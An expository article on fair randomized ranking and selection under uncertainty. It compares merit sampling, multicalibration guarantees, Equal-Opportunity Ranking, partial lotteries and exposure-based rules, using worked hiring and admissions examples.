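Ana, Ben and Cleo have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 of being suitable, so many draws will contain ties. Singh and colleagues need their assumption that no two candidates have equal merit, because with ties Ana is at least as good as Ben with probability 0.8 and Ben is at least as good as Ana with probability 0.7. No ranking can put Ana above Ben 80 percent of the time and Ben above Ana 70 percent of the time. Breaking ties at random, which is equivalent to adding a tiny random amount to each merit, solves this. Ana then ranks above Ben with probability 0.55, which is the 0.3 probability that only Ana is suitable plus half of the 0.5 probability of a tie.

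To find Ana's chance of coming first, suppose first that she is suitable. Ben and Cleo are both unsuitable with a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and Ana then comes first for certain. Exactly one of them is suitable with a probability of 0.5, which leaves Ana with half a chance, and both are suitable with a probability of 0.15, which leaves her with a third. If Ana is unsuitable, she can come first only by winning a three-way tie with the others. Altogether, her chance is

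0.6 × (0.35 + 0.5/2 + 0.15/3) + 0.4 × 0.35/3 = 0.437.

The other entries follow in the same way (the rows and columns may not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding):

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Exposure | Exposure under fixed sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.437 | 0.327 | 0.237 | 0.761 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.352 | 0.347 | 0.302 | 0.721 | 0.63 |
| Cleo | 0.212 | 0.327 | 0.462 | 0.648 | 0.5 |

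Ana is twice as likely as Cleo to be suitable but gets only 17 percent more exposure, compared with 100 percent more under the fixed sort. The earlier arrangement, which put Ana first 70 percent of the time and Ben first 30 percent, is also random, but Cleo never gets above third place. That arrangement is φ-fair only for φ = 0, so adding randomness to a sort does not by itself make it fairer in this sense.

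### Why chances should match probabilities

The case for treating Ana and Ben similarly does not explain why Cleo's chance of first place should be exactly 21.2 percent. *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty* (Devic, Kempe and colleagues, 2023) describes the original top-k requirement as "somewhat ad hoc" and derives it from a more general principle, the *lifting axiom*. Imagine that the principal learns everyone's merit and then applies a rule that is fair when merits are known, such as sorting by true merit. Before the merits are revealed, each candidate has some chance of each outcome. The axiom requires the real procedure to give candidates at least φ times those chances, so that they do not lose out because the principal is uncertain.

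Merit sampling gives applicants the same chances as in the imagined world, where the best applicant always goes first. But the drawn merits contain no new information about the real ones, so the best applicant often doesn't go first. If ties for the best applicant are also broken by lot, the best of our three goes first only 36 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent under the fixed sort. A critic can therefore say that sorting rewards actual merit more often, but it does so only for Ana. When Cleo is the best applicant, she goes first 21 percent of the time under merit sampling and never under the sort.

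The lifting axiom also covers people with different preferences. Suppose two applicants have similar qualifications, but one prefers job X and the other prefers job Y. Each can have their first choice, and assigning the jobs by coin flip would only make them worse off. Devic and colleagues therefore base fairness on each person's chance of getting one of their own top k choices. When merits are known, they call an assignment fair if nobody prefers a job that went to someone less qualified for it.

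*Improving Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty* (2024) points out that this extension's guarantees protect only one side of the market, such as applicants but not employers, and proposes axioms for both. In *Fairness in the Assignment Problem with Uncertain Priorities*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2023) study a similar problem in which a school or employer is unsure who should have priority. They prove that two natural fairness requirements, stochastic envy-freeness and likelihood envy-freeness, are incompatible, so uncertainty about merit doesn't lead to a single fair procedure once people have different preferences.

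### Exact computation with discrete labels

In their 2024 paper on stability, Devic and colleagues adapt merit sampling to models that predict one of a few labels, such as "suitable". The principal draws a label for each candidate from the predicted probabilities, sorts by label and breaks ties at random. Because the draws are independent, they can't reflect errors shared across candidates, such as grade inflation, but the table can be computed exactly.

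Suppose Ana has drawn a certain label, g of her rivals have drawn better ones and j have drawn the same one. She is equally likely to land in any position from g + 1 to g + j + 1, so her chance of each is 1/(j + 1). The remaining task is to find the probability of each combination of j and g. Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm uses *dynamic programming*, which builds the answer by adding one rival at a time. Let A(t, j, g) be the probability that, among the first t rivals, j have the same label as Ana and g have a better one. Then

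A(t, j, g) = s × A(t − 1, j − 1, g) + b × A(t − 1, j, g − 1) + w × A(t − 1, j, g),

where s, b and w are the probabilities that rival t has the same, a better or a worse label. The calculation starts from A(0, 0, 0) = 1. If Ana is suitable, it gives 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15 for zero, one and two suitable rivals, as in the example above. The algorithm repeats this for each label, weights the results by Ana's own label probabilities and adds them up.

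Devic and colleagues give a running time of O(n⁴ + n³L) for n candidates and L labels. The recurrence needs a separate set of values for each label, so a direct implementation seems to take time proportional to n⁴L. The two running times differ little when there are only two or three labels.

A principal that can accept small errors can estimate the table by drawing many orders and counting where each candidate lands. For 1,000 candidates, a bound proved by Singh and colleagues implies that about 76,000 draws are enough to bring every estimated chance of reaching the top k within one percentage point of the true chance, with a probability of at least 99.9 percent. This takes roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion, and it also works when the errors in the predicted scores are correlated.

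The number of labels affects how random the ranking is. If the only labels are "suitable" and "unsuitable", two applicants who are certain to be suitable have equal chances of ranking above the other, even if one would be much better at the job. Merit sampling can produce a fixed order of n candidates only if no two of them could receive the same label, which requires at least n labels. An employer with 30 applicants and three labels will therefore always randomize to some extent, however good its predictions are.

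### Why the table is stable

The proof that merit sampling is 1-stable uses coupling. For each candidate, we draw one label from the old predictions and one from the new, and link the two draws so that the labels differ as rarely as possible. If Ana's probability of being suitable rises from 0.50 to 0.51, her two labels need to differ only 1 percent of the time. In general, a candidate's two labels differ with a probability equal to half the sum of the absolute changes in that candidate's predicted label probabilities.

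Devic and colleagues use this to bound how much the numbers of better and equal rivals can change. They treat the candidate's own label separately and add the two effects, which gives 1-stability. Coupling everyone's labels at once gives a tighter bound. If no label changes and we break ties the same way, the order stays the same. The probability that at least one label changes is at most half the total change in the predictions, so merit sampling with independent labels is ½-stable.

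An example from Devic and colleagues shows that no smaller constant works with three or more labels. Suppose Ana is equally likely to be extremely relevant or irrelevant, while everyone else is certain to be suitable. She comes last half the time. If the model becomes certain that she is irrelevant, two of her probabilities change by ½ each, for a total of 1, and her chance of coming last rises from ½ to 1.

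Stability also preserves the model's fairness in the ranking, where fairness means treating similar people similarly. Suppose we can measure how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and the model's predictions for them differ by at most β times that distance. Devic and colleagues prove that, under an anonymous and γ-stable rule, the two people's chances of getting any given position differ by at most 2βγ times the distance, or β times the distance when γ = ½. The result doesn't help two equally able applicants whom the model scores at 0.8 and 0.2. It also requires a measure of similarity between people, and Singh and colleagues designed their axiom to avoid needing one.

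A related guarantee about accuracy is weak for long lists because the prediction errors for all the candidates add up. If a model is off by one percentage point for each of 100 applicants, even the tighter bound allows an entry in the table to be wrong by 1, which rules out nothing. The census experiment suggests that real errors would affect the table much less, since retraining changed it by only about a hundredth of the permitted amount.

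### Rare but enormous merit

Merit sampling uses only the order of the merits. Singh and colleagues prove that applying any increasing function to all the merits, such as the square root when merits are positive, does not change which rankings are φ-fair. This can be an advantage because the employer doesn't need to decide exactly how much an extremely relevant applicant is worth. In the earlier example, one applicant was certain to be suitable and another had a 40 percent chance of being extremely relevant. The fixed sort depended on whether the employer valued an extremely relevant applicant at 2 or 3, but merit sampling puts the second applicant first 40 percent of the time in both cases.

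The same property seems wrong when the stakes are very uneven. Suppose A's merit is certain to be 1, while B's has a 1 percent chance of being 1,000 and is otherwise 0. B's expected merit is 10, so a fixed sort puts B first. A 1-fair ranking puts B first only 1 percent of the time, and would do the same if B's possible merit were a billion. Singh and colleagues recognize that this would prevent a research funder from concentrating on risky projects that might change the world.

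They reply that the problem is the definition of merit. If the funder measures merit by citations but cares mainly about rare breakthroughs, it should define merit differently, for example as the probability that a project attracts more than 100,000 citations. B then has a merit of 1 percent and A has 0, so B always ranks first. In their view, the framework is useful partly because it forces principals to state what they really value.

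The problem with this reply is that it would also justify the fixed sort. Once merit is defined as a probability that the model outputs, the principal is no longer uncertain about it. An employer could define Ana's merit as her probability of being suitable, which is 0.6, and the fixed sort would become 1-fair. Singh and colleagues give no formal limit on such redefinitions, but a natural one would be that merit must describe the candidate's work and not the principal's estimate of it. The funder could then define merit as whether a project passes 100,000 citations. With ties broken at random, B would go first 50.5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, which may still be too seldom for a funder that wants breakthroughs.

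### Judgements inside the posterior

Merit sampling is fair only relative to the posterior, so if the posterior is biased against a group, the ranking is too. Singh and colleagues accept this and argue that judgements about bias belong in the posterior, where other people can examine them. They describe an admissions officer who thinks that wealthy applicants get higher test scores partly because they can afford tutors. The officer could subtract points from those applicants' scores, but Singh and colleagues would prefer that the officer state a distribution of academic potential for each combination of test score and wealth, which others could challenge.

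Setting these distributions can take considerable judgement, as the researchers' own experiment at KDD, a data-mining conference, showed in 2020. They built a system that recommended conference papers to participants based on scores for how well each paper matched a person's interests. Since reviewers had accepted every paper, the researchers assumed that each was relevant to somebody, so they gave a wider distribution to papers that scored low for everyone. A paper whose best score was 0.9 got a standard deviation of 0.1, and one whose best score was 0.5 got 0.3. This gave unusual papers a better chance of reaching the top. The assumption is reasonable, but the researchers did not derive it from data on what people read.

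An auditor can test some posteriors against outcomes, for example by checking whether ads with a predicted click rate of 5 percent get clicks 5 percent of the time. This is harder in hiring, because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Nobody can directly observe "academic potential". A principal that prefers to sort also has a reason to overstate its confidence, since merit sampling with a very narrow posterior gives almost the same order every time. Even an honestly reported posterior may be much wider for some groups than others, and Rastogi and Joachims object that merit sampling does not account for this.

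### Ignorance and chance

The principal also has to decide which kinds of uncertainty to include. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having seen too little data, and more data would remove it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from later events that nobody can predict, such as whether a new employee gets along with their manager. Singh and colleagues include both, listing limited training data and noisy features as sources of uncertainty, along with the random process that eventually reveals merit, such as whether an item sells.

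The definition of merit can greatly change a ranking. Suppose ad A got 60 clicks from 1,000 views and ad B got 50 clicks from the same number. If merit is the ad's long-run click rate, A is better with a probability of about 84 percent and should go first that often. After 100,000 views with the same click rates, A would almost always go first. If merit is whether the next user clicks, the ads will usually tie because neither gets a click. With ties broken at random, A goes first only 50.5 percent of the time overall, and more data with the same click rates would not change that. Even an ad with a 6 percent click rate would go ahead of one with a 1 percent rate only 52.5 percent of the time.

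For ads, merit sampling makes sense only if merit means something like the long-run click rate, because sampling individual clicks would produce an almost random page. In an experiment with film ratings, Singh and colleagues similarly defined a film's merit as its average rating across all users. They mention that a personalized system could use each user's own rating, which would stay uncertain even if the average were known exactly.

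Hiring is harder because each applicant has only one career, so the employer cannot observe a long-run rate. A predicted probability of 0.6 may mean that a better test would show whether Ana is suitable, or that people exactly like her succeed 60 percent of the time. The version with discrete labels treats these cases alike. It also treats a 0.6 based on 10 similar applicants the same as one based on 10,000, since only the final probability enters the draw. This matters because the case for giving Cleo a chance seems strongest when her low score reflects how little the employer knows about her. If the employer already knows everything that anyone could, giving her a turn adds a second lottery to the one that will decide how she performs.

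### Rules that do without a posterior

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) argue in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that uncertainty alone does not give a principal a reason to randomize. They prove that a principal with a complete probability model can maximize its expected utility with a deterministic choice, whatever its utility function. This result extends the averaging argument for sorting. It does not contradict Singh and colleagues, who randomize for the sake of the candidates, but it means that a principal that trusts its posterior needs the fairness axiom, or some other goal, to justify merit sampling.

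Goldberg and colleagues also doubt that principals usually have such a model. In peer review, probabilistic models of reviewers' errors have worked poorly, and funders rarely have reliable data on true quality to test them against. Goldberg and colleagues instead propose giving each candidate a range of possible quality, such as the range between the lowest and highest review score. If two candidates' ranges overlap, the principal treats either one as possibly better. Their algorithm, MERIT, chooses selection probabilities that maximize the expected number of truly top candidates selected in the worst case the ranges allow. If two candidates with overlapping ranges compete for one place, picking either outright might miss the better one, while a coin flip gives the better one a 50% chance, whichever it is.

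If one candidate's range lies entirely above another's, MERIT never selects the lower one without the higher one. Merit sampling has no such rule. Suppose two candidates' merits are normally distributed with equal, independent uncertainty, and the ranges covering the middle 50 percent of each distribution just fail to overlap. Merit sampling still ranks the weaker candidate first about 17 percent of the time. On data from 353 Swiss grant applications, MERIT accepted 28.3 percent outright, gave another 3.4 percent a 50 percent chance and rejected the rest. Rejected applicants may find MERIT's decisions easier to accept than losing to someone clearly weaker.

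However, under MERIT, a candidate's chance of selection can fall when more places become available. In one of its designers' examples, two proposals compete for one grant and each has a chance of ½. When a second grant is added, one of them wins for certain, but the other competes with two weaker proposals and its chance falls to ⅓. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can both always achieve the best worst-case result and avoid such reversals. Merit sampling avoids them because a candidate ranked first is also in the top two.

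Ranges can also make a selection unstable, because a small change in one review can create or remove an overlap. In a follow-up, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, find that changing one review by one point can shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing lottery designs, using data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss funder. They make stability the direct goal and leave uncertainty out of the model. Their *Clipped Linear Lottery* gives candidate i a selection probability of

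pᵢ = w × scoreᵢ + b,

replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The principal chooses the slope w, and the algorithm sets b so that the probabilities add up to the number of places. For one interview and a slope of 2, b is −0.6, and Ana, Ben and Cleo get chances of 60, 40 and 0 percent. A slope of 1 gives them about 47, 37 and 17 percent. The earlier rule that sorts two candidates once their scores are 5 percentage points apart is the same lottery with a slope of 20.

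Unlike merit sampling, this lottery depends on the size of the differences between scores, so stretching the scale changes everyone's chances. Goldberg and colleagues recommend it to principals who trust their scale and want to limit the influence of any single review, and they suggest ranges for those who don't. The formula does not connect the slope to how uncertain the scores are. If two employers had the same scores and chose the same slope, they would give Cleo the same chance, even if one had years of hiring data and the other had almost none.

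## When the model knows less about some groups

Merit sampling passes on any bias in the predictions, so how fairly it treats a group depends on the model. Devic and colleagues prove that merit sampling gives a group the right positions on average if the predictions for that group are right on average. Rastogi and Joachims want more than this, because predictions can be right on average for a group and still give no indication of which members are suitable.

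### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Nobody can check whether Ana's probability of being suitable is really 0.6, since she either turns out to be suitable or doesn't. A group's average probability is easier to check. If a model gives 1,000 women an average probability of 0.4, about 400 of them should be suitable. A model that passes this test for every group on a chosen list is *multiaccurate*.

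Let f(x) be the predicted probability that person x has a certain label, f*(x) the true probability, and C the list of groups. The model is multiaccurate with error α if

|E[1(x ∈ S) × (f*(x) − f(x))]| ≤ α

for every group S in C and every label. Here x is a random person from the whole population, and 1(x ∈ S) is 1 if that person belongs to S and 0 otherwise. The groups can overlap. Devic and colleagues have simple ones in mind, such as women aged 45 to 65.

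Small groups get little protection because the average is taken over the whole population. With α = 0.01, the model can be off by up to 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half of the population, and by up to 50 points for one that makes up 2 percent.

Group averages can also hide errors inside a group. Suppose half of the women have a true probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.4, but the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 either way, so the model is multiaccurate for women, although badly overconfident. A model is *calibrated* if, among the people to whom it gives a probability p, a fraction of about p are suitable. *Multicalibration* requires this within every group in C. Formally, the inequality must also hold when we count only the group members whose predictions fall in the same narrow interval, such as 0.85 to 0.95. The model above is not multicalibrated, because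 only 60 percent of the women it scores at 0.9 are suitable.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses in hundreds of models to correct predictions that are off for particular groups. The company names the features that matter, such as age and country, without having to define each group. Decision trees then identify combinations of those features and the model's own predictions where the predictions are off, and correct those predictions. This repeats until the results on separate data stop improving. In live tests, the method beat a standard recalibration technique on 24 of 27 models.

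An employer has far fewer outcomes to learn from and may not know which groups its applicants belong to. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) studies what can be done without that group information. An off-the-shelf language model may also be biased. Castleman and colleagues found that the models they tested were less likely to over-assess white men than other applicants.

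### From unbiased predictions to unbiased positions

The theorem compares two rank-probability tables. One, r, comes from applying merit sampling to the model's predictions, and the other, r*, comes from applying it to the true probabilities. Suppose the n candidates are a random sample from the population, and i is one of them, picked at random. If the model is multiaccurate and there are L labels, then

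|E[1(i ∈ S) × (r*(i,k) − r(i,k))]| ≤ Lnα

for every group S in C and every position k. The list C must include the whole population as one of its groups. If the model is also multicalibrated, the same bound holds among group members with similar predictions.

In the proof, a candidate's position depends on the candidate's own label and the rivals' labels. Each rival is a random person from the population, so the rival's label follows the population average, and errors about particular people matter only if they shift that average. The candidate's own label adds at most Lα to the error, and each of the n − 1 rivals adds at most another Lα.

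A fixed sort gives no such guarantee. Devic and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally common types of people, all of whom have a 50 percent chance of being suitable. The model gives type 1 a probability of 0.5 + α and type 2 a probability of 0.5 − α. If people were ranked by their true probabilities, everyone would be tied and type 1 would get first place half of the time. But a fixed sort on the predictions puts a type 1 person first whenever there is one in the pool, which is 99.9 percent of the time with ten candidates. This happens for any α above zero, however small. Under merit sampling with α = 0.01, type 1 gets first place about 51 percent of the time.

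This is the stability problem again, now affecting a whole group. It arises because the two types are equally good. If their true scores were far apart, a small bias would not change the sort. The principal loses nothing in the example, since anyone it puts first is equally likely to be suitable. Better group predictions help a principal that cares only about its own results, even without randomizing. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) proves that choosing a matching from multicalibrated predictions does about as well as any way of adjusting the original predictions.

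### How much the bound guarantees

The bound Lnα is much weaker than it looks. Only one candidate can hold position k, so the candidates' average probability of holding it is 1/n. The left side of the inequality therefore can't exceed 1/n, even if the model's errors leave group S with no chance of getting that position.

Multiplying both sides by n gives a more natural quantity, the change in the chance that position k goes to a member of S. The theorem limits this change to Ln²α. Since no probability can change by more than 1, the limit is informative only if it is below 1. With 100 candidates and three labels, that requires α to be below 1/30,000. With α = 0.01, the limit is 300.

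Very few models could be that accurate. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² records for a fixed list of groups, and 1/ε³ if the list grows as ε shrinks. (Its ε adds up the errors over all score intervals, so it differs slightly from α.) Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 1/30,000 would take 900 million records in the first case and 27 trillion in the second. A less demanding compromise is a model that is multiaccurate over the groups but calibrated only for the population as a whole. According to *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025), this takes about as much computation as multiaccuracy alone.

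Merit sampling performs far better than the bound suggests. With two labels, first place goes to a random person among those drawn as suitable, so a group's chance of getting it is almost exactly its share of the total predicted suitability. Suppose that two groups are equally large and half of each is suitable, but the model overrates one group by 2 percentage points and underrates the other by 2, which corresponds to α = 0.01. The overrated group gets first place 52 percent of the time instead of 50, and adding more candidates doesn't make this worse. The error can be larger in the middle of the list if the model also misjudges how many people are suitable overall, but it then grows roughly with the square root of n, while the bound grows with n².

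Devic and colleagues give a similar guarantee for a principal that uses merit sampling with probability φ and a fixed sort otherwise, but their bound on the error is larger by 1 − φ. With n candidates the error can't exceed 1/n anyway, so for 100 candidates the bound is useful only if the principal uses merit sampling more than 99 percent of the time.

### Shared errors and overconfidence

The theorem assumes that candidates are independent draws from one population and that their labels are also independent. Real applicant pools often break both assumptions. Suppose Ana competes with two graduates of a new training course, and all three have a 0.5 probability of being suitable. The employer has never hired anyone from the course, so it knows only that both graduates are suitable if the course is good and neither is if it is bad. If the employer draws the three labels independently, each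 person comes first a third of the time. If it draws one label for both graduates, as it should, Ana comes first 42 percent of the time and each graduate 29 percent. All three scores are correct, so a test for multiaccuracy would not reveal the problem. Devic and colleagues leave correlated merits as an open question and note that sites such as LinkedIn train their models on highly correlated data.

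Overconfidence instead harms individual women. With two labels, a group's chance of holding a position depends only on average predictions, so the overconfident model that gives women 0.9 and 0.1 still gives women as a whole the right share of each position. But when a woman with a true probability of 0.6 competes with one at 0.4, merit sampling should put the first ahead 60 percent of the time, and with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 it does so 90 percent of the time.

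Overconfidence can vary between groups. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), researchers told language models to answer questions as people of different genders, races and ages. The gap between confidence and accuracy varied noticeably with the persona for Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B, but much less for two Llama models. These are older models answering test questions, so the result is only weak evidence of how current models would score applicants.

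### Right on average, but uninformed

A model can satisfy both definitions for a group by giving every member the group's average, which is calibrated for the group but doesn't distinguish between its members. Rastogi and Joachims base their argument on such a case, the selective college with 12,000 applicants for 500 places. The model has a lot of information about the 10,000 majority applicants and gives 1,000 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.01. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives all of them 0.1. The scores are calibrated within each group.

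A fixed sort starts with the 1,000 applicants who score 0.9. The college reads about 556 files, finds 500 suitable students, and stops. It never opens a minority applicant's file, although about 200 minority applicants are suitable.

Merit sampling helps less than one might expect. It draws about 990 majority applicants and 200 minority applicants as suitable and puts them at the top in random order. Minority applicants get about 17 percent of the top positions, which matches their share of the suitable people. But the 200 minority applicants are a random tenth of their group, so only about 20 of them are actually suitable. In the majority, the draw includes 90 percent of the applicants scored at 0.9, so it includes most of the suitable ones. Once its places are filled, the college has admitted 49 percent of the suitable majority applicants and 6 percent of the suitable minority applicants.

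This is consistent with the theorem that the positions match those from the true probabilities. If these predictions are the true probabilities, the error is zero. The two approaches differ on what a group is owed. Merit sampling gives each group its expected share of the positions, while Rastogi and Joachims want suitable people to have the same chance of being seen regardless of group.

A model may have less information about a group because it was trained on fewer of its members, or because a feature that is informative for others is missing for them. Rastogi and Joachims mention students who have no grades in advanced courses because their schools don't offer them. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) reports how well single features, such as age or education, predicted the incomes of full-time workers in all 50 US states. Across 400 comparisons between two groups, the feature was about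 equally informative for both in only 27 percent, and more than twice as informative for one group in 26 percent. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers, so the minority is not always the group the model has less information about.

Ordinary fairness tests can miss such differences. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) describes a language model that correctly links the pronoun "his" to a nurse, but with almost as much uncertainty as a random guess. When the pronoun fits the stereotype, the model is correct and confident. A test that counts correct answers shows no difference between the two cases. In credit scoring, *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) proposes measuring directly whether prediction errors are larger for some groups.

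### Equal-Opportunity Ranking

Rastogi and Joachims take a completely random order as their model of fairness between groups. On average, the top k of a random order contains the same fraction of each group's suitable candidates, for every k. They want to keep this property while finding many more suitable people. Their measure of unfairness is the gap

gap(k) = (expected suitable from A in the top k) / (expected suitable in A) − (expected suitable from B in the top k) / (expected suitable in B).

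If scores are calibrated within a group, the expected number of suitable candidates in that group is the sum of its members' scores. *Equal-Opportunity Ranking* keeps the gap close to zero at every position. The algorithm sorts each group by score, then fills each position with the next candidate from A or B, whichever would leave the smaller gap.

Their main example has 25 people, 17 in group A and 8 in group B, and the scores in each group add up to 4. The top scores in A are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the top two in B are both 0.6. For each position, the algorithm picks from the group that leaves the gap closer to zero. Choosing from A first would create a gap of 0.9/4, or 0.225, while choosing from B creates one of −0.15, so B goes first. For position 2, another B would leave a gap of −0.30, but an A leaves 0.075, so A is next. For position 3, an A would leave 0.30 and a B leaves −0.075,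 so B is next. The algorithm then picks A, which leaves a gap of 0.15 and makes the top four B, A, B, A.

Other methods do worse on the same example:

| Method | Size of the gap in the top four |
|---|---|
| Fixed sort | 0.83 |
| Equal exposure for both groups | 0.58 |
| Proportional representation | 0.50 |
| Merit sampling (one typical draw) | 0.29 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 0.15 |

The fixed sort fills all four positions from group A. Proportional representation gives B only one, because A is about twice as large. Equal exposure errs in B's favor instead, giving its 8 members as much total exposure as A's 17, so B gets most of the top positions. Narrowing the gap lowers the expected number of suitable people in the top four from 3.3 under the fixed sort to 3.0.

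Rastogi and Joachims prove that the gap never exceeds a limit that depends only on the best candidate in each group. In this example, the limit is the average of 0.225 and 0.15, or about 0.19. They also prove that the ranking finds nearly as many suitable people as any ranking with the same gap could. The method takes little longer than sorting, and it extends to more than two groups by keeping the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups small.

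It also worked with scores from a trained model. Rastogi and Joachims ranked people in US census data by their predicted chance of earning more than $50,000, then measured the gap using actual incomes. The gap stayed close to zero for Black and white people in Alabama and for four racial groups in New York. They also used the gap to audit Amazon's product search, comparing Amazon's own brands with others. They found hints that Amazon favoured its own brands in some positions, but call this inconclusive because their model predicted relevance from product titles, while Amazon may use other information, such as star ratings.

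### One ranking or the average of many

The comparison with merit sampling depends on how one measures the gap. The 0.29 figure is for a single typical draw. If we first average A's and B's shares over many draws, some of the differences cancel. By a rough calculation from the example's scores, merit sampling's average gap is then about 0.1, slightly smaller than the 0.15 for Equal-Opportunity Ranking. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that researchers differ on whether to average before or after taking the size of the gap.

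Rastogi and Joachims ran a test with invented scores in which the model could easily tell the members of one group apart but not those of the other. The gaps, added up over all positions, came to 1.07 for their method, 11.8 for merit sampling and 15.4 for the fixed sort. A completely random order got 5.96 even though it is perfectly fair by their axiom, so this measure penalizes any method that randomizes.

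As with stability, the single ranking matters more to a job applicant and the average more to an advertiser. But merit sampling does badly in the admissions case even on average.

### The price of equal shares

The cost of Equal-Opportunity Ranking depends on how little the model knows. In the 25-person example, the principal finds 9 percent fewer suitable people in the top four. The admissions case is much more expensive. The table shows what happens, on average, if the college reads files in order until it has found 500 suitable students:

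| Order | Files read | Majority students admitted | Minority students admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sort | 556 | 500 | 0 |
| Merit sampling | 716 | 488 | 12 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1,302 | 416 | 84 |
| Random order | 5,042 | 416 | 84 |

Equal-Opportunity Ranking needs about a quarter as much reading as a random order to achieve the same result, but more than twice as much as the fixed sort. If the college could read only 556 files, it would find about 213 suitable students instead of 500. A college that must fill its class might hire more readers, which a recruiter with one free afternoon can't do.

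The extra reading helps only if reviewers recognize suitable people when they see them. Rastogi and Joachims assume that they do, but evidence from human evaluators is less encouraging. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), evaluators judged candidates from two groups. They misjudged candidates who were atypical of their group more often when one group was stronger on average than when the groups were equal. The difference was about 3 percentage points when the researchers supplied the information and 7 points when evaluators chose what to look at. A suitable applicant from a group with a low average is atypical in this sense. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) assumes in its model of hiring that recruiters judge minority applicants' materials less precisely. If so, moving more of these applicants up the list would produce fewer hires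 than the scores predict.

Individual applicants can also object. In the admissions case, the college reads the files of about 840 minority applicants who score 0.1 and skips about 540 majority applicants who score 0.9. The skipped applicants can fairly say that each of them was more likely to be suitable. Rastogi and Joachims reply that their rule applies the same formula to both groups, without designating either as disadvantaged. Applying the rule still requires knowing each applicant's group, which may be illegal in hiring.

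The formula divides each score by the group's total, so multiplying every score in a group by the same number doesn't change the ranking. This is useful if the model underrates a whole group by a constant factor. But if a group has only one member, that person's score is the group's total, so it has no effect. The algorithm puts this applicant in the same place with a score of 0.1 as with 0.9, at about the point where it has placed half of the other group's expected suitable candidates. Groups of one or two would be common on the freelance marketplace, where many postings draw few applications.

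The method also doesn't help anyone relative to others in their own group, because it keeps the order of their scores. Rastogi and Joachims say that combining fairness between groups with fairness within them is an open problem. In one sense, keeping that order loses the decision-maker the least value. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) studies an employer that inspects candidates one at a time and must select equally from two groups on average. Apart from ties, the best policy raises the values of the under-represented group and keeps the order within each group. In an example with four candidates, this policy gives the employer an expected value of 6.56, compared with 5.75 if the employer flips a coin to choose a group and searches only that group.

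Equal-Opportunity Ranking produces one fixed order, so it also has the usual problem with ties. In the admissions case, the college reads only 840 of the 2,000 minority applicants' files, although all 2,000 have the same score. A principal could keep the balance between the groups and draw the order within each group by merit sampling. The principal would find fewer suitable people this way if scores differ within a group, but not if all its members have the same score.

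### Gaps that cancel out

Every group-based method depends on someone choosing the right groups. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, show how a ranking can look fair overall while treating both women and men unfairly. They study the other side of the job market, where a site ranks job offers for people looking for work. A ranking serves a user well if it gives a lot of exposure to offers that interest them.

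In a simulation of a site with 8,000 users and 300 offers, women and men had the same interests, but the historical data left out some of women's interest in managerial jobs and some of men's interest in administrative jobs. Rankings trained on this data served women and men equally well on average. But as more of the data went missing, women got worse rankings of managerial offers and men got worse rankings of administrative ones. The two gaps cancelled out, so a check for equal average quality did not detect them.

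Taturyan and colleagues instead require equal quality within each category. They train several ranking models and pick one at random for each ranking, with probabilities that keep the gaps small. In the simulation, this closed the gaps in every category, but only by making the order more random, which made the rankings worse for both women and men.

A rule based only on gaps between groups commonly risks lowering everyone to the same level. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026), a simulated tutor chose exercises by Thompson sampling, the learning method that inspired merit sampling. The difference in final ability between two groups of students fell to 0.02, but only because both groups learned less. The reference group's final ability fell from 0.922 to 0.856.

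To prevent this, Taturyan and colleagues let the site set a minimum quality for each category. With film ratings, setting the target at 90 percent of the original level narrowed the gap between women and men in all six genres, and no genre's quality changed by more than 10 percent. An earlier method that compares only how often each genre appears in women's and men's lists closed the gap for romance films by halving the quality of women's rankings. The minimum can also make the problem unsolvable. In the simulated job site, requiring at least 90 percent of the original quality left the method with a single ranking model and the gaps largely unchanged.

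## Setting shares of attention and drawing matching orders

Merit sampling sets each candidate's chance of landing in each position, and those chances determine the candidate's exposure. A second family of rules starts from exposure. The principal decides how much exposure each candidate should get, usually in proportion to predicted score, then looks for a set of orders, and probabilities for drawing them, that gives each candidate that amount on average.

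### Exposure in proportion to score

Suppose two applicants have scores of 0.80 and 0.79, and the two positions have weights of 1 and 0.63. A fixed sort gives the first applicant 59 percent more exposure for a score that is about 1 percent higher. Dividing the total exposure of 1.63 in proportion to the scores would give them 0.82 and 0.81. If the first applicant is on top with probability p, that applicant's average exposure is p + 0.63(1 − p), so the first applicant should be on top about 51 percent of the time to receive 0.82.

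Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give an example with six applicants for a software job. Three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A fixed sort gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. (Singh and Joachims put the women's shortfall at 30 percent, but by their own weights it is 45 percent.)

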